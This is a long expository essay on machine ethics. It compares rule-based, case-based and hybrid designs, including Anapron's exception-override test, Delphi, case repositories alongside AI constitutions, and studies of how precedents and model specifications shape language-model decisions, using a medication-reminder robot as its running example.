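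The follow-up study, Blass and Forbus's *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning* (2023), bears directly on whether principles apply to more situations than cases do. It used the same generalizations in two ways on 100 cases, 71 in which somebody was liable and 29 in which nobody was. One method compared each case with a generalization by analogy. The other converted each generalization into an if-then rule, which requires all its conditions to hold. The program had to identify who had done what to whom, which is harder than answering yes or no.

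| Method, first answer only | Liable (71) | Not liable (29) | All (100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules made from generalizations | 23 | 24 | 47 |
| Analogy to generalizations, strictest version | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| Analogy to generalizations and single cases | 14 | 3 | 17 |

The rules clearly covered more cases than analogy to the same generalizations did. Blass and Forbus suggest that this is because the program tries every rule, whereas an analogy can fail if the program picks the wrong generalization first. When they checked the analogical methods' answers against the real verdict and allowed up to six attempts, most of the rules' advantage disappeared. A working system could not make this check, because it would not know the real verdict.

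The score on cases without liability is weak evidence that the rules are correct, because the program concludes that nobody is liable whenever no rule applies. Rules that never applied to any case would have scored 29 out of 29. In the 2022 experiment, rules from ordinary SAGE generalizations did score 29 out of 29, even though SAGE had learned no correct generalization of trespass. A moral system that defaulted to "permissible" whenever no principle applied would have the same flaw, and a test set with many permissible actions would hide it.

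Unmerged cases also mattered more than the trolley experiment suggested. When the program could use both generalizations and unmerged cases, 11 of its 17 correct first answers came from unmerged cases. A system that discarded them after generalizing from the other cases would lose the precedents that resemble nothing else in the library.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, are more pessimistic about analogy in general. They argue that drawing analogies to novel situations is likely to remain infeasible because it requires a comprehensive store of common-sense knowledge. Their argument is strongest against systems whose knowledge people have to enter by hand, and may be weaker against a language model that has learned from a great deal of ordinary text.

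Other work by the group addresses the problem of bad examples. In the supplement to the 2015 experiment, Blass and Forbus say that machines should follow their owners' norms when making decisions, except when the owners are criminals or psychopaths. Learning from cases provides no way to make that exception. Olson (2022) argues more generally that a system that learns its norms only from the people around it has no normative basis, because it treats whatever they do as what they should do.

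Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, respond by adding written moral prohibitions to a program that learns norms. They trained the program on testimony that contradicted the right answers, then tested it with questions adapted from research on children's moral development. It still judged the moral questions correctly and kept learning ordinary conventions. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) address conflicts between norms. They represent a norm as one agent's belief that a behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible in a given context, and write common strategies for resolving conflicts as formal axioms.

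## Rules with exceptions, and which part has the last word

MoralDM follows its written principles when they conflict with an analogy. Rule-first systems instead let a stored exception override a default such as "notify the doctor of every refusal".

This design needs far fewer cases because ordinary refusals require no precedent. The hard decision is now whether an exception is close enough to the current case to override the rule, and the system must have a test for this.

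### Anapron's override test

The most carefully worked-out test of this kind comes from a program that pronounces surnames. Golding and Rosenbloom (1996), in *Improving Accuracy by Combining Rule-based and Case-based Reasoning*, describe Anapron, which starts from spelling rules that are fairly good but often fail on names of foreign origin. For each decision, the program takes three steps:

1. Apply the rules to get a provisional answer.
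2. Search the stored cases in which the same rule gave a wrong answer, and look for one that resembles the new problem.
3. If the resemblance passes a test, copy the answer from that exception. Otherwise, keep the rule's answer.

The search is manageable because Anapron files each stored case in advance under the rules that apply to it, as an example for or against each one. Golding and Rosenbloom also considered weighing the examples in a rule's favour, but decided against it because the library would then need examples of every kind of situation where the rule is right, as well as those where it fails.

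Resemblance alone is not enough for an override. Anapron takes the features that the exception and the new problem share and forms a temporary rule, which gives the exception's answer to anything with those features. It then tries the temporary rule on the other cases filed under the original rule. The temporary rule's *accuracy* is the share of these cases it gets right. Its *significance* is 1 minus the probability p of doing at least that well by chance. The exception overrides the rule when

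similarity ≥ SS₀ and accuracy ≥ A₀ and (significance ≥ S₀ or similarity ≥ SS₊)

SS₊ is a higher similarity threshold than SS₀, so a very close resemblance can make up for a lack of statistical support.

To calculate p, suppose the temporary rule applies to n stored cases and is right about m of them, and that a share r of all the cases filed under the original rule have the exception's answer. The temporary rule fits the exception by construction, so Anapron leaves that case out:

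p = Σ C(n−1, k) rᵏ(1−r)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m−1 to k = n−1

Golding and Rosenbloom illustrate the test with a toy car insurer. One rule classes every student as an attentive driver, which makes a student in ordinary traffic a low risk. Smith is a 21-year-old student who lives in a fraternity house at Stanford. The library contains the case of Johnson, a 19-year-old student from the same house, who counts as inattentive. The two cases agree on five fields, which exceeds the threshold SS₀ of 4. The temporary rule applies to four stored students and is right about three, so its accuracy is 0.75, above the required 0.66. Four of the ten students filed under the original rule are inattentive, which gives r = 0.4 and a significance of 0.648, above the required 0.50. Johnson's case therefore overrides the original rule, and Smith becomes a medium risk.

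The result depends on the significance threshold and the formula used. Golding and Rosenbloom report that their data gave little basis for choosing among thresholds from 0 to 0.65, and that they chose 0.50 somewhat arbitrarily. At 0.65, Smith would have remained a low risk. But the formula is an approximation, and the exact calculation gives 0.667, which would pass even at 0.65.

Johnson's record poses a further difficulty. The insurer's files record only that he was a medium risk, so the program has to infer why. He may have been inattentive, he may have been attentive but driven in hostile traffic, or the rule that combines the two may be wrong. Each explanation breaks exactly one rule. The program chooses inattention because its designers set it to treat violations of the student rule as less serious than others. A moral case base has the same problem if it stores only verdicts. When an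 ethicist overrules the robot's decision to notify, the verdict alone doesn't show whether the robot overestimated the harm or undervalued the patient's autonomy, and correcting one error would affect different patients than correcting the other.

### A tablet that eases the pain

The case of the patient from the first section who refuses a tablet that would noticeably ease but not end her pain shows how the test would work in the medication robot. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the robot notifies by default, and ethicists have judged twenty refusals. They agreed with the default in fifteen and preferred keeping quiet in five, so r = 5/20 = 0.25.

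The nearest exception is the case of the patient who refused a little extra comfort. The robot compares six features: harm from a missed dose, size of the benefit, clarity of the refusal, risk to other people, whether the medicine only relieves symptoms, and whether the patient understands what it does. The two cases match on all but the size of the benefit, so their similarity is 5/6, or 0.83.

The temporary rule contains the five shared features. It applies to four stored refusals, and keeping quiet was the right choice in three of them, so its accuracy is 0.75. Its significance is 0.84. If SS₊ is 1, only an identical refusal needs no statistical support, and the verdict depends on the other three thresholds.

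| Similarity needed | Accuracy needed | Significance needed | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Keep quiet |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Notify |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Notify |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Notify |

None of these settings is obviously unreasonable, but the content of the temporary rule should worry a designer more. The rule can't include the size of the benefit, because the two refusals differ in that feature. But suppose the fourth stored refusal, where notifying was right, came from the patient whose debilitating symptoms the medicine would have ended. Then her case differs from the comfort case only in the size of the benefit, and the new tablet's benefit falls between the two. An ethicist would want to know how much relief is enough to justify calling the doctor, and adjusting the thresholds changes the verdict without answering that question.

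Anapron's thresholds are based on data. The program treats each stored case in turn as if it were new and finds all the analogies to it. An analogy is helpful if it would correct a wrong answer from the rules and harmful if it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The program recommends the thresholds that minimise the number of helpful analogies rejected plus the number of harmful ones accepted, and a person makes the final choice.

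This procedure counts both mistakes equally, which is sensible for surnames. The robot, however, calls the doctor needlessly if it rejects a helpful analogy, and fails to alert the doctor when it should if it accepts a harmful one. A designer who thought one failure to alert the doctor was as bad as ten needless calls would have to give that error ten times the weight, which would usually make the test stricter.

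A strict test has a drawback when the case base is small. If the temporary rule applies to no stored case except the exception itself, p is 1 and the significance is 0. The exception can then override the rule only if its similarity reaches SS₊. This protects against a badly recorded case, but moral case bases are often tiny, and in a library with one exception of each kind, the robot would follow its rule almost everywhere.

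### What the exceptions added

Golding and Rosenbloom measured how much rules and cases each contributed by removing some of each. They tested Anapron on 400 surnames that were not in its dictionary, 100 at each of four levels of rarity. The full system had 648 rules and 5,000 stored names. The table gives the percentage of acceptable pronunciations.

| Rules kept | No cases | 1,000 cases | 5,000 cases |
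| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default rules only | 19 | 27 | 36 |
| All rules | 56 | 65 | 68 |

Rules and cases together did better than either alone, and the rules mattered more. Adding the rest of the rules gained 32 to 38 percentage points, depending on how many cases were available, while adding all the cases gained 12 to 17. With all the rules in place, the first 1,000 cases added nine points and the next 4,000 added three.

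Golding judged these pronunciations himself and calls himself an unusually harsh judge. In a separate test with 14 listeners, where some of the names could be in the dictionary, Anapron scored 86 per cent. Three commercial systems scored between 89 and 93 per cent, and two people reading the names scored 93. Anapron's designers attribute its lower score to its rules and cases, which they had assembled quickly from whatever they could get.

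The override test was also too strict. Golding and Rosenbloom (1994) report in *The Evaluation of Anapron* that the program missed helpful analogies far more often than it accepted harmful ones. Large changes to any single threshold generally reduced accuracy, although lowering SS₀ sometimes improved it and made the program slower. So the 68 per cent may understate what 5,000 exceptions could contribute under a better test.

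One of their examples suggests another weakness. For the surname Keidel, the German rule gives the second *e* the sound it has in Frege, but an analogy with Vogel gives it the sound in "bell". The temporary rule is right about all seven stored names it applies to, yet its significance is only 0.71. The formula then implies that r is about 0.81, so roughly four-fifths of the names filed under the German rule already had the other sound. When a rule is usually wrong in the same way, agreement among its exceptions is unsurprising, so the significance falls. The test therefore makes an override harder where the rule is least reliable, although a rule that is wrong so often needs rewriting more than it needs a list of exceptions.

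Golding and Rosenbloom note that Anapron could turn its exceptions into rules by saving each temporary rule and placing it just ahead of the rule it corrects. They chose not to do this because each temporary rule includes every shared feature and would hardly ever apply again. A shorter rule would apply more often, but it would also be more likely to cover situations where it is wrong. GenEth's driving principle has something like a saved exception in the clause that allows the car to stop a speeding driver unless doing so would put people at greater risk.

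### Programs that argue and programs that must choose

Law has long combined rules with precedents. CABARET, one of the best-known programs to do the same, combines a rule-based reasoner with a case-based one. Edwina Rissland and David Skalak described it in 1991 and applied it to the American tax deduction for a home office. Hunt and Miles explain that either reasoner can run on its own, and that a separate controller uses heuristics to decide which task each should perform next.

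Golding and Rosenbloom report a heuristic by which CABARET's controller looks for cases that discredit a rule when the rule produces a conclusion the user doesn't want. Suppose a teacher claims a tax deduction for the study where she marks essays, and a rule excludes it because her principal place of business is the school. If CABARET is working for the teacher, it will search for taxpayers in a similar position who won. It has no reason to search if it is working for the tax authority, which wants the rule's conclusion.

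The search for exceptions therefore depends on which side the user is on. That suits the preparation of a legal argument, since a court will hear the other side and decide. Golding and Rosenbloom point out that such a program can report all the evidence without resolving the conflict. A robot with a patient in front of it can't leave the conflict unresolved, and letting it search for exceptions only when the rule goes against the action it would otherwise choose would be a bad idea.

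Another legal program, IKBALS II, avoids some conflicts between rules and cases by using cases to interpret the rules. It starts with the rules and turns to cases only when it reaches an open-textured term, one that further rules cannot interpret. "Principal place of business" could be such a term. In the medication dilemma, a rule might require the robot to report every refusal that risks serious harm, and stored cases would show what counts as serious. But the robot still needs a stored case that matches, so a new kind of harm creates the same gap as before.

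Programs that must return a single answer have settled conflicts between cases and general knowledge in several ways. CELIA, a program that learns car repair by predicting what an expert mechanic will do next, follows a case if one applies and otherwise uses its general knowledge. This makes sense because its cases come from an expert, while its general knowledge is that of a novice. In a moral system, the principles might be more reliable than the cases, for example if a committee debated the principles for years and crowd workers judged each case in seconds.

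DANIEL, a program for legal interpretation, takes into account similarity, the legal force of the rule-based and case-based arguments, and how vague the relevant terms are. A hospital could use this idea to mark some rules as binding, so that similarity to a stored case could never override them. Somebody would have to decide which rules deserve that status, but that decision would be easier to see than one built into a similarity threshold of 0.83.

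Ross Quinlan's method for predicting numbers avoids choosing a winner. It takes the answer from the nearest stored case and corrects it by the difference that a model predicts between the two cases. If S is the stored case, T the new one, A(S) the stored answer and M the model's prediction, the result is

A(S) + M(T) − M(S)

A moral system could apply this to ratings of how acceptable people find an action. Suppose people rated keeping quiet 80 out of 100 in the comfort case, and a principle-based model predicts 70 for that case and 55 for the tablet that eases pain. The combined estimate for the tablet case is 80 + 55 − 70 = 65. Any error the model makes equally in both cases cancels out. The method needs ratings instead of plain verdicts, and it works badly if the nearest case differs from the new one in a way the model doesn't represent.

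### A learned judge and stated moral rules

There is less evidence for moral versions of these hybrids. Van Rysewyk (2015), in *A hybrid bottom-up and top-down approach to machine medical ethics*, combined rule utilitarianism and prima facie duties with case-based reasoning in a system whose judgments matched those of medical professionals in six clinical simulations. These results are encouraging, but they can't establish how such a system should resolve a conflict between its theories and its cases.

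*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments about everyday situations. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as OK, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It produces these answers without looking up a written rule or a stored case, although they resemble a rule with an exception. Whatever it learned from the judgments is in its weights, so there is no exception for a person to inspect and no override threshold to adjust.

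Delphi was right on 92.8 per cent of the judgments held back from the same collection, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model of the time. As with the Dutch driving-licence decisions, this result is weak evidence of how well the system would handle unfamiliar kinds of situation.

The early version of Delphi had trouble with exceptions to the law. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, its developers wrote that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. Harder examples were running one in an emergency and stealing money to feed hungry children, which people might overlook. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, argues that the system can only approximate the judgments of the population it was trained on, and that a crowdsourced collection is unlikely ever to be diverse enough.

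Jiang and colleagues had left room for stated principles from the start. They traced Delphi's design to Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a procedure that works upwards from people's judgments and in 1971 added constraints that work downwards from theory. Delphi implemented the first half. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents a later, hybrid version that checks the learned judge against stated moral rules.

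Such a check is most valuable in strange situations, since a rule against killing applies however unusual the method. But if a rule against killing animals always prevailed, the hybrid would again judge it wrong to kill a bear to save a child, and it would lose the sensitivity to context that made the learned judge worth having. The rules would have no effect if the learned judge always prevailed. A useful hybrid has to let each part prevail in some cases, so it needs some equivalent of Anapron's test.

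Anapron can test an exception because it records which stored case the exception came from. A neural network's verdict has no such source, but a designer could still retrieve the training judgments closest to the new situation and calculate how often people accepted killing an animal to save somebody. The network would propose the exception, which would override the rule only if enough of those judgments supported it.

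### Exceptions that follow from a rule's purpose

People can also recognise an exception they have never encountered if they know what the rule is for. In *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), Zhijing Jin, Sydney Levine and colleagues tested whether language models could predict such judgments. Their MoralExceptQA dataset contains 148 short scenarios about breaking one of three rules, which forbid cutting in line, cannonballing into a swimming pool and interfering with other people's property.

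They also wrote a series of prompts that had a model consider questions such as the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose from breaking it. The prompted model beat the existing models they tested by 6.2 points on F1, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses. These results are for 2022 language models and don't show how current ones would perform. The test was narrow even for 2022, with 148 scenarios and three rules.

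The idea behind the prompts matters more here than the score. Suppose a patient refuses her medicine while the doctor is at the bedside. The case base has no exception for this, and in all the nearest stored refusals, the preferred action is to notify the doctor. But the rule's purpose is to make sure the doctor knows, and this doctor already does. A system that reasoned from that purpose would not send a notification, while one that compared features might record the doctor's presence as a minor difference, or not record it at all.

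Letting a model work out exceptions from a rule's purpose covers more cases than a list of exceptions can, but it removes the safeguard of a person's judgment behind each stored exception. The model's exceptions rest only on its own account of what the rule is for, and a clever enough account can excuse nearly anything. Designers could reasonably let the model propose exceptions but require a person's approval before any of them overrides an important rule.

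### How people extend a rule with exceptions

Psychologists have studied whether people who encounter something new follow a rule they have learned or copy the nearest exception. In *Rules and Exemplars in Category Learning* (1998), Michael Erickson and John Kruschke taught people to classify rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a line inside them. A rule based on one of these dimensions was right for most of the rectangles, but a few exceptions belonged to categories of their own.

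The important test used figures beyond the range of the training examples, including some whose nearest training example was an exception. A system that copied the nearest case would have treated these as exceptions too, but people mostly followed the rule. Erickson and Kruschke explained this with a model called ATRIUM, which has one component for rules and another for remembered examples. A gate learns from experience how much weight to give each component for a given figure, so in effect it learns an override test.

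Researchers disagreed about whether the results require a separate rule component. Robert Nosofsky and Mark Johansen argued in 2000 that models based only on remembered examples could explain much of the evidence for multiple systems. In 2007, Pedro Rodrigues and Jaap Murre offered a modified model of this kind that came closer to people's answers. Stephen Denton, Kruschke and Erickson replied in 2008 with another experiment, in which people again extended the rule, even near an exception, and the modified model failed to fit the data. The dispute is mainly about what produces this behaviour.

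These experiments support reading an exception narrowly only when the system has no reason for it, as with a case base that stores only features and verdicts. The exceptions in the experiments were arbitrary. Nothing about one rectangle explained why it broke the rule, so there was no reason to expect its neighbours to break it too. Moral exceptions usually have reasons that apply more widely. Somebody who learns that it is acceptable to run a red light while taking a dying passenger to hospital will probably extend this to a dying driver.

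### The exceptions nobody stored

A rule with exceptions always returns a verdict, but its list of exceptions is a case base and has gaps like any other. Golding and Rosenbloom acknowledge this limit in their own system: "any unillustrated problems cannot be corrected."

A system that consults cases first can treat the lack of a match as a signal that the situation may be new. A rule-first system gets no such signal when it finds no matching exception, because the same thing happens in ordinary situations. Using all its rules and cases, Anapron pronounced all 400 test names, and Golding found 32 per cent of the pronunciations unacceptable. The absence of a good analogy could mean that a name followed the rules or that its exception was missing from the dictionary.

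The problem is likely to be worst for unusual situations. In a test with 10,000 names, Anapron found fewer very close analogies as the names became rarer, although the number of less close ones did not fall significantly. A dictionary is also least likely to contain the right exception for a rare name. A robot whose stored exceptions came from common kinds of refusal would have similar trouble with the patient who observes a day of silence. If nobody had judged a case like his, and the robot's default were to call somebody whenever a patient didn't answer, it would disturb him.

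That error is mild because the default is cautious. If the default were to keep quiet and the stored exceptions marked the refusals worth reporting, a missing exception could mean that the system doesn't report a patient's refusal of the antibiotic that protects her husband. The two designs could contain the same judged cases and agree on every one. A designer who expects the list to be incomplete should therefore choose the default based on the harm it would do in cases nobody thought to store.

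## Written constitutions behind retrieved cases

A language model reads both judged cases and written principles as ordinary text. It does not need an ethicist to score duties, as GenEth does, or someone to write rules that separate means from side effects, as MoralDM does. A case-first hybrid is therefore easy to build, with a case base for the kinds of situation people have judged and a constitution for everything else.

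### From a request to an answer

Suppose a language model runs the medication robot, and a patient refuses the antibiotic that would protect her frail husband. The system takes five steps:

1. *Describe the situation.* The model writes a short account of the refusal, including the risk to the husband.
2. *Retrieve cases.* The system finds the stored refusals whose text is closest to this account.
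3. *Test each case.* The model considers whether the reasons behind each old verdict apply here. None of the stored refusals endangered anyone else, so it rejects them all.
4. *Fall back.* The model reads the constitution, finds a principle about protecting the household, and decides to notify the doctor.
5. *Name the source.* The robot records that no case fitted and that it relied on this principle.

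The program running these steps can log whether it used a case or the constitution, but a claim that one particular principle decided the matter depends on the model's account of its own reasoning.

Researchers have built most of the parts separately. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) built and tested steps 2 and 3. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to collect the judged cases and carried out part of it. Anthropic trains its Claude models on written principles using a method called Constitutional AI. The switch in step 4 is still a proposal in this line of work. Feng and colleagues want cases to complement constitutions but did not build the switch, and Chen and Zhang leave ways of combining the two to later research.

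### Collecting the cases

Feng and colleagues started with 33 legal questions that people might ask a chatbot, many from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In six workshops, 20 legal experts considered which of five kinds of response would be appropriate, from a warning about content policy to a specific answer with facts. They also named the details that affected their choice. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data. The experts wanted to know whether any users were minors, where the company operated and whether its advertisers also collected data.

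GPT-4 then rewrote the question several times, changing one of these details each time. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect data separately, and in a third they share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each kind of response would be. The paper describes this step but reports no ratings and no test of a language model that uses the finished repository.

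The variations are the most useful idea here. For the medication robot, the same method could turn the comfort case into a series where the medicine brings slight comfort, then noticeable relief, then an end to the pain. People's verdicts on the series would show where their answer changes, which no similarity threshold can do. But, like GenEth's prompts, the series cannot cover a consideration that nobody has named.

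Feng and colleagues expect gaps in the case repository. They propose adding any question that lacks a close precedent and having experts and the public help judge it. This can improve later answers but doesn't help the person asking now, so the system still needs something to fall back on.

### Precedents that bind

Chen and Zhang compared past decisions with written guidelines as a basis for new decisions. The tasks were to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities and to rate the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5 as two groups of people would. For each item, the system retrieved 15 past cases, and a language model classified them one at a time as precedents or not. The verdicts in the accepted cases determined the answer. In the comparison condition, the model received only the written guidelines.

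According to the version of the paper presented in 2025, precedents did significantly better than guidelines in four of the five groups. In those four, precedents made the model's decisions match the group's own 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points more often. When people made the decisions, the gain was 16.0 to 23.3 points. Neither gain was statistically significant in the fifth group, r/AmItheAsshole, which Chen and Zhang describe as much more permissive.

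Reading the cases was not enough to produce these gains. The human participants also gave a final decision without being bound by the precedents they had chosen. In the four successful groups, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions from guidelines alone. In r/AmItheAsshole, however, free decisions beat the guidelines by 20 points.

This is good evidence that past decisions carry information that written rules leave out, since moderators often act on unwritten norms. But it is poor evidence about what to do when no past case applies, because Chen and Zhang drew the precedents and the test items at random from the same data. Their experiment, like the Dutch driving-licence study, therefore contained few wholly new situations.

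The test for a precedent also needs to change before it could trigger a fallback. The prompt includes the past decision, and the model judges whether the case supports a similar one. A model already inclined to remove a comment can accept the cases that ended in removal and reject the rest. The fallback should trigger when the situation is new, but the model might also reject every case because it disagrees with the old verdicts. Hiding the verdicts until the model has judged relevance would help to distinguish these two reasons for rejection.

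### Supplying both every time

Many designers would skip the test and give the model the rules and the nearest cases together. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, examined this arrangement with decisions on refunds, insurance payments and similar requests. They told the model to apply the written policy and also showed it three past cases.

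In one example, a customer wants a refund for a game bought nine days ago and played for three hours, because an update removed the co-op mode advertised on the store page. The policy guarantees refunds for games played for less than two hours and leaves other requests to discretion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model, never approved the request in six tries when the three past cases ended in denial. When the researchers changed only the recorded decisions to approvals, it approved the request all six times.

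For 65 close calls under nine public policies, the researchers used past cases that were near-copies of each request and varied their facts and recorded verdicts. The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates. Without any past cases, the rate was 55.1 per cent.

| Verdict recorded on the past cases | Their facts support approval | Their facts support denial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
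| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the verdicts in the past cases from denial to approval raised approvals by 41.7 points on average. The facts of those cases had the opposite effect, because a request looked weaker next to past cases that deserved approval, and the model approved it less often. The drop was not simply a correction of lenient decisions, since it was about the same size for requests that human annotators would have approved as for those they would have denied.

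Another test gave each request the past cases retrieved for a different request under the same policy. The effect of the recorded verdicts fell to 9 points, but the effect of the facts was still 22. A poorly matched case can therefore sway a decision even when the model largely ignores its verdict. Step 3 of the pipeline would prevent this by removing such cases before the model decides.

The pipeline has the opposite weakness. Once a case passes the test, its verdict decides the outcome, and the model never checks it against the constitution. The combined design includes the policy, which can limit a bad precedent, but how well it does so is uncertain. On requests outside the selected close calls, changing the verdicts moved approvals by only 4 points, but those past cases were not near-copies of the request. The large effects in the table come from requests that the researchers chose because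 DeepSeek wavered on them, so they overstate the effect on an ordinary claim.

### Statutes, precedents and what lies behind them

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares language models with judges and Constitutional AI with Ronald Dworkin's legal philosophy. In Dworkin's account, a judge first finds the interpretations that fit past decisions, then chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo compares case-based alignment with the work of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that judges mostly reason by analogy. People can agree on how a case should be decided without agreeing why, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement.

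Caputo's simplified judge begins with statutes and constitutions, uses precedents to establish what their words mean, and turns to justice or policy when several readings remain. This order differs from the pipeline's. Because precedents are part of how she understands the rule, she never puts them aside to consult it.

Caputo argues that a model told to be "just" or "fair" has to rely on whatever those words mean in its training data, and that judged examples would fix their meaning. But a hybrid system falls back on its constitution only when no judged example is close, so it relies on the constitution's wording in the situations where the case base gives the least guidance on how to interpret it.

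Caputo proposes joining principles and cases earlier. People who help write a constitution would also judge sample cases for each principle, and the model would learn the principle together with its applications. If people who started from different principles reached the same verdict on a case, that would count as one of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements. Caputo suggests this as a direction for experiments and reports no test of it.

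Caputo is less satisfied with the existing repositories. Any two cases are alike and different in infinitely many ways, as Sunstein says, and a collection of cases doesn't determine which similarities matter. Feng and colleagues let experts decide which ones do. Caputo objects that this excludes other people's views at the first step, and suggests letting a model vary the cases freely while the public judges the results.

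The essay also stated in 2024 that nobody had yet used the case-based approach to train or align a language model. That claim now needs qualifying. Chen and Zhang had already steered models' decisions with cases in the prompt, and Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, have since trained models on a short safety code with illustrative cases. Those cases were curated or model-generated examples of safety reasoning, so the claim may still hold for a repository of public judgments of the kind Feng and colleagues want.

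### Principles that do not rest on observed verdicts

So far, the argument for a constitution has been the practical one that it covers situations the cases miss. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) make the stronger claim that a machine's ethical principles need a justification that does not come from observing what people do or think.

The argument starts from the gap between "is" and "ought". Many people find deception unethical, but it does not follow that deception is unethical. A designer can close the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to share our values, whatever they are, but further observation cannot justify that premise.

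They also argue that verdicts used as training data can be biased. People make prejudiced decisions without noticing, even when these conflict with their own moral beliefs. Using ethicists' verdicts does not solve the problem, because studies have found that irrelevant factors can also sway professional philosophers' judgments. Designers need some standard for deciding which verdicts belong in the training data, and learning that standard from the same verdicts would be circular.

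In their own hybrid, machine learning therefore supplies only facts, not norms. Applying an ethical principle to a proposed action yields a *test proposition*, a factual statement that must be true for the action to be ethical. To adapt this to the robot, suppose a principle permits silence only if it puts nobody at risk without their consent. The test proposition is that the refusal endangers no one else, or only people who have accepted the risk. Medical data can help establish whether this is true, while surveys of how people feel about notifying doctors are irrelevant.

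The first argument is weaker against a case base than it seems, because a verdict such as "The robot ought to notify" is already normative. A principle that follows from many such verdicts is an ought derived from other oughts. The is-ought gap arises only if the system's only reason for accepting a verdict is that somebody gave it. This reply does not answer the argument from bias, because a designer can sincerely accept a prejudiced verdict.

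An independent principle can also add information that an induced one lacks, such as the risk to the husband, because its writers can draw on more than the judged cases. They may know about infectious disease or have an argument about consent. Their principle can even contradict the cases. Suppose doctors had overruled women's refusals more readily than men's. A program trained on those verdicts could learn to give a woman's refusal less weight, but a written principle that a patient's sex is irrelevant would contradict that whole pattern.

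The pipeline wastes this second advantage because it consults the principle only when no stored case matches. If a woman's refusal closely resembles the stored ones, the system will copy their prejudiced verdict. An independent principle can correct the case base only if the system also applies it to situations that do match, at least as an audit.

Written principles are not always independent in the required sense either. Anthropic based some of its early principles on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In a later experiment, as Caputo recounts, it collected suggestions from about a thousand people and reduced them to 75 principles. Popular support for a principle is still a fact about people, just like popular support for a verdict. Kim and colleagues want principles that ethical theory justifies, but they say that defending the ones they use is beyond the scope of their paper.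 Their approach also faces the old difficulty that philosophers have not agreed on an ethical theory.

### Where a constitution runs out

A constitution of any length will contain principles that conflict and words that people read differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, looked for these conflicts and ambiguities in model specifications, the documents in which developers state how their models should behave. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and used pairs of them to generate more than 300,000 requests in which serving one value makes it hard to serve the other. One request is about whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness.

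Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 according to how far it favoured a value, and measured the spread of the scores. At least two models differed meaningfully on over 220,000 requests. On more than 70,000, the divergence was much greater, with some models favouring a value that others opposed.

The researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification to connect disagreement with faulty guidance. On requests that divided the models most, all five broke the specification 5 to 13 times as often as on other requests. Many of these failures involved principles that no single answer could satisfy. For example, under the specification, models should assume good intentions but also restrict dangerous information. If a user asks for risky material that might have a legitimate research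 use, helping could enable harm, but refusing means assuming bad intentions.

The researchers report thousands of contradictions and ambiguities. Each is a request that exposes a problem, so one badly worded pair of principles could account for many of them. The requests were also designed to cause conflict, so the totals do not show how often an ordinary user would meet one. Claude models supplied the list of values and did most of the scoring, and differences in the models' training could explain some of the disagreement. Even so, the models used as judges often disagreed about what the specification required. Three of them assessed whether answers complied, with only moderate agreement (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

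A broad final clause might close these gaps. Caputo describes an Anthropic experiment with a model whose only principle was, roughly, to do what is good for humanity. The model behaved surprisingly well, though specific principles gave the researchers better control. The researchers also warned that such a broad principle leaves the AI system to decide what it means. Sunstein illustrates the danger of reasoning from broad principles with *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court allowed compulsory sterilisation. He thinks Justice Holmes went wrong by reasoning from the general public welfare without testing that idea against narrower principles that earlier cases supported.

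These gaps are hard for the system to detect. A retrieval program can report that it found no match, but a language model with a contradictory constitution will usually produce a fluent answer anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that models tended to take arbitrary positions between the conflicting principles. Their measure of disagreement suggests a second test after the fallback, in which the system could give the same situation and constitution to several models and refer the case to a person if their verdicts split. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, since models trained on similar text may share a mistaken reading.

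### One guess, many matches

If the system stored the verdict the model reasoned from the constitution as a new case, similar patients would then receive similar treatment and the system would need to fall back less often. A court's ruling on a novel dispute also becomes a precedent, but a judge has authority to decide and publishes reasons that later courts can examine. In the pipeline, as in a moral version of the diagnosis program CASEY, no person would have given the new verdict.

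Suppose the constitution-based step gets a certain kind of refusal wrong one time in five, independently each time, and 50 such refusals arrive. If the system judges each one separately, it will make about ten errors, and a reviewer will be able to see from the mixed verdicts that something is unsettled. If it stores the first verdict and copies it to the rest, there is an 80 per cent chance of no errors and a 20 per cent chance of 50. The average is still ten errors, but the verdicts now all agree, so the reviewer gets no such warning.

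If the system also stores the copies, the original guess appears to gain support. By the fourth refusal, a search for the three nearest cases returns three that agree, all derived from that guess.

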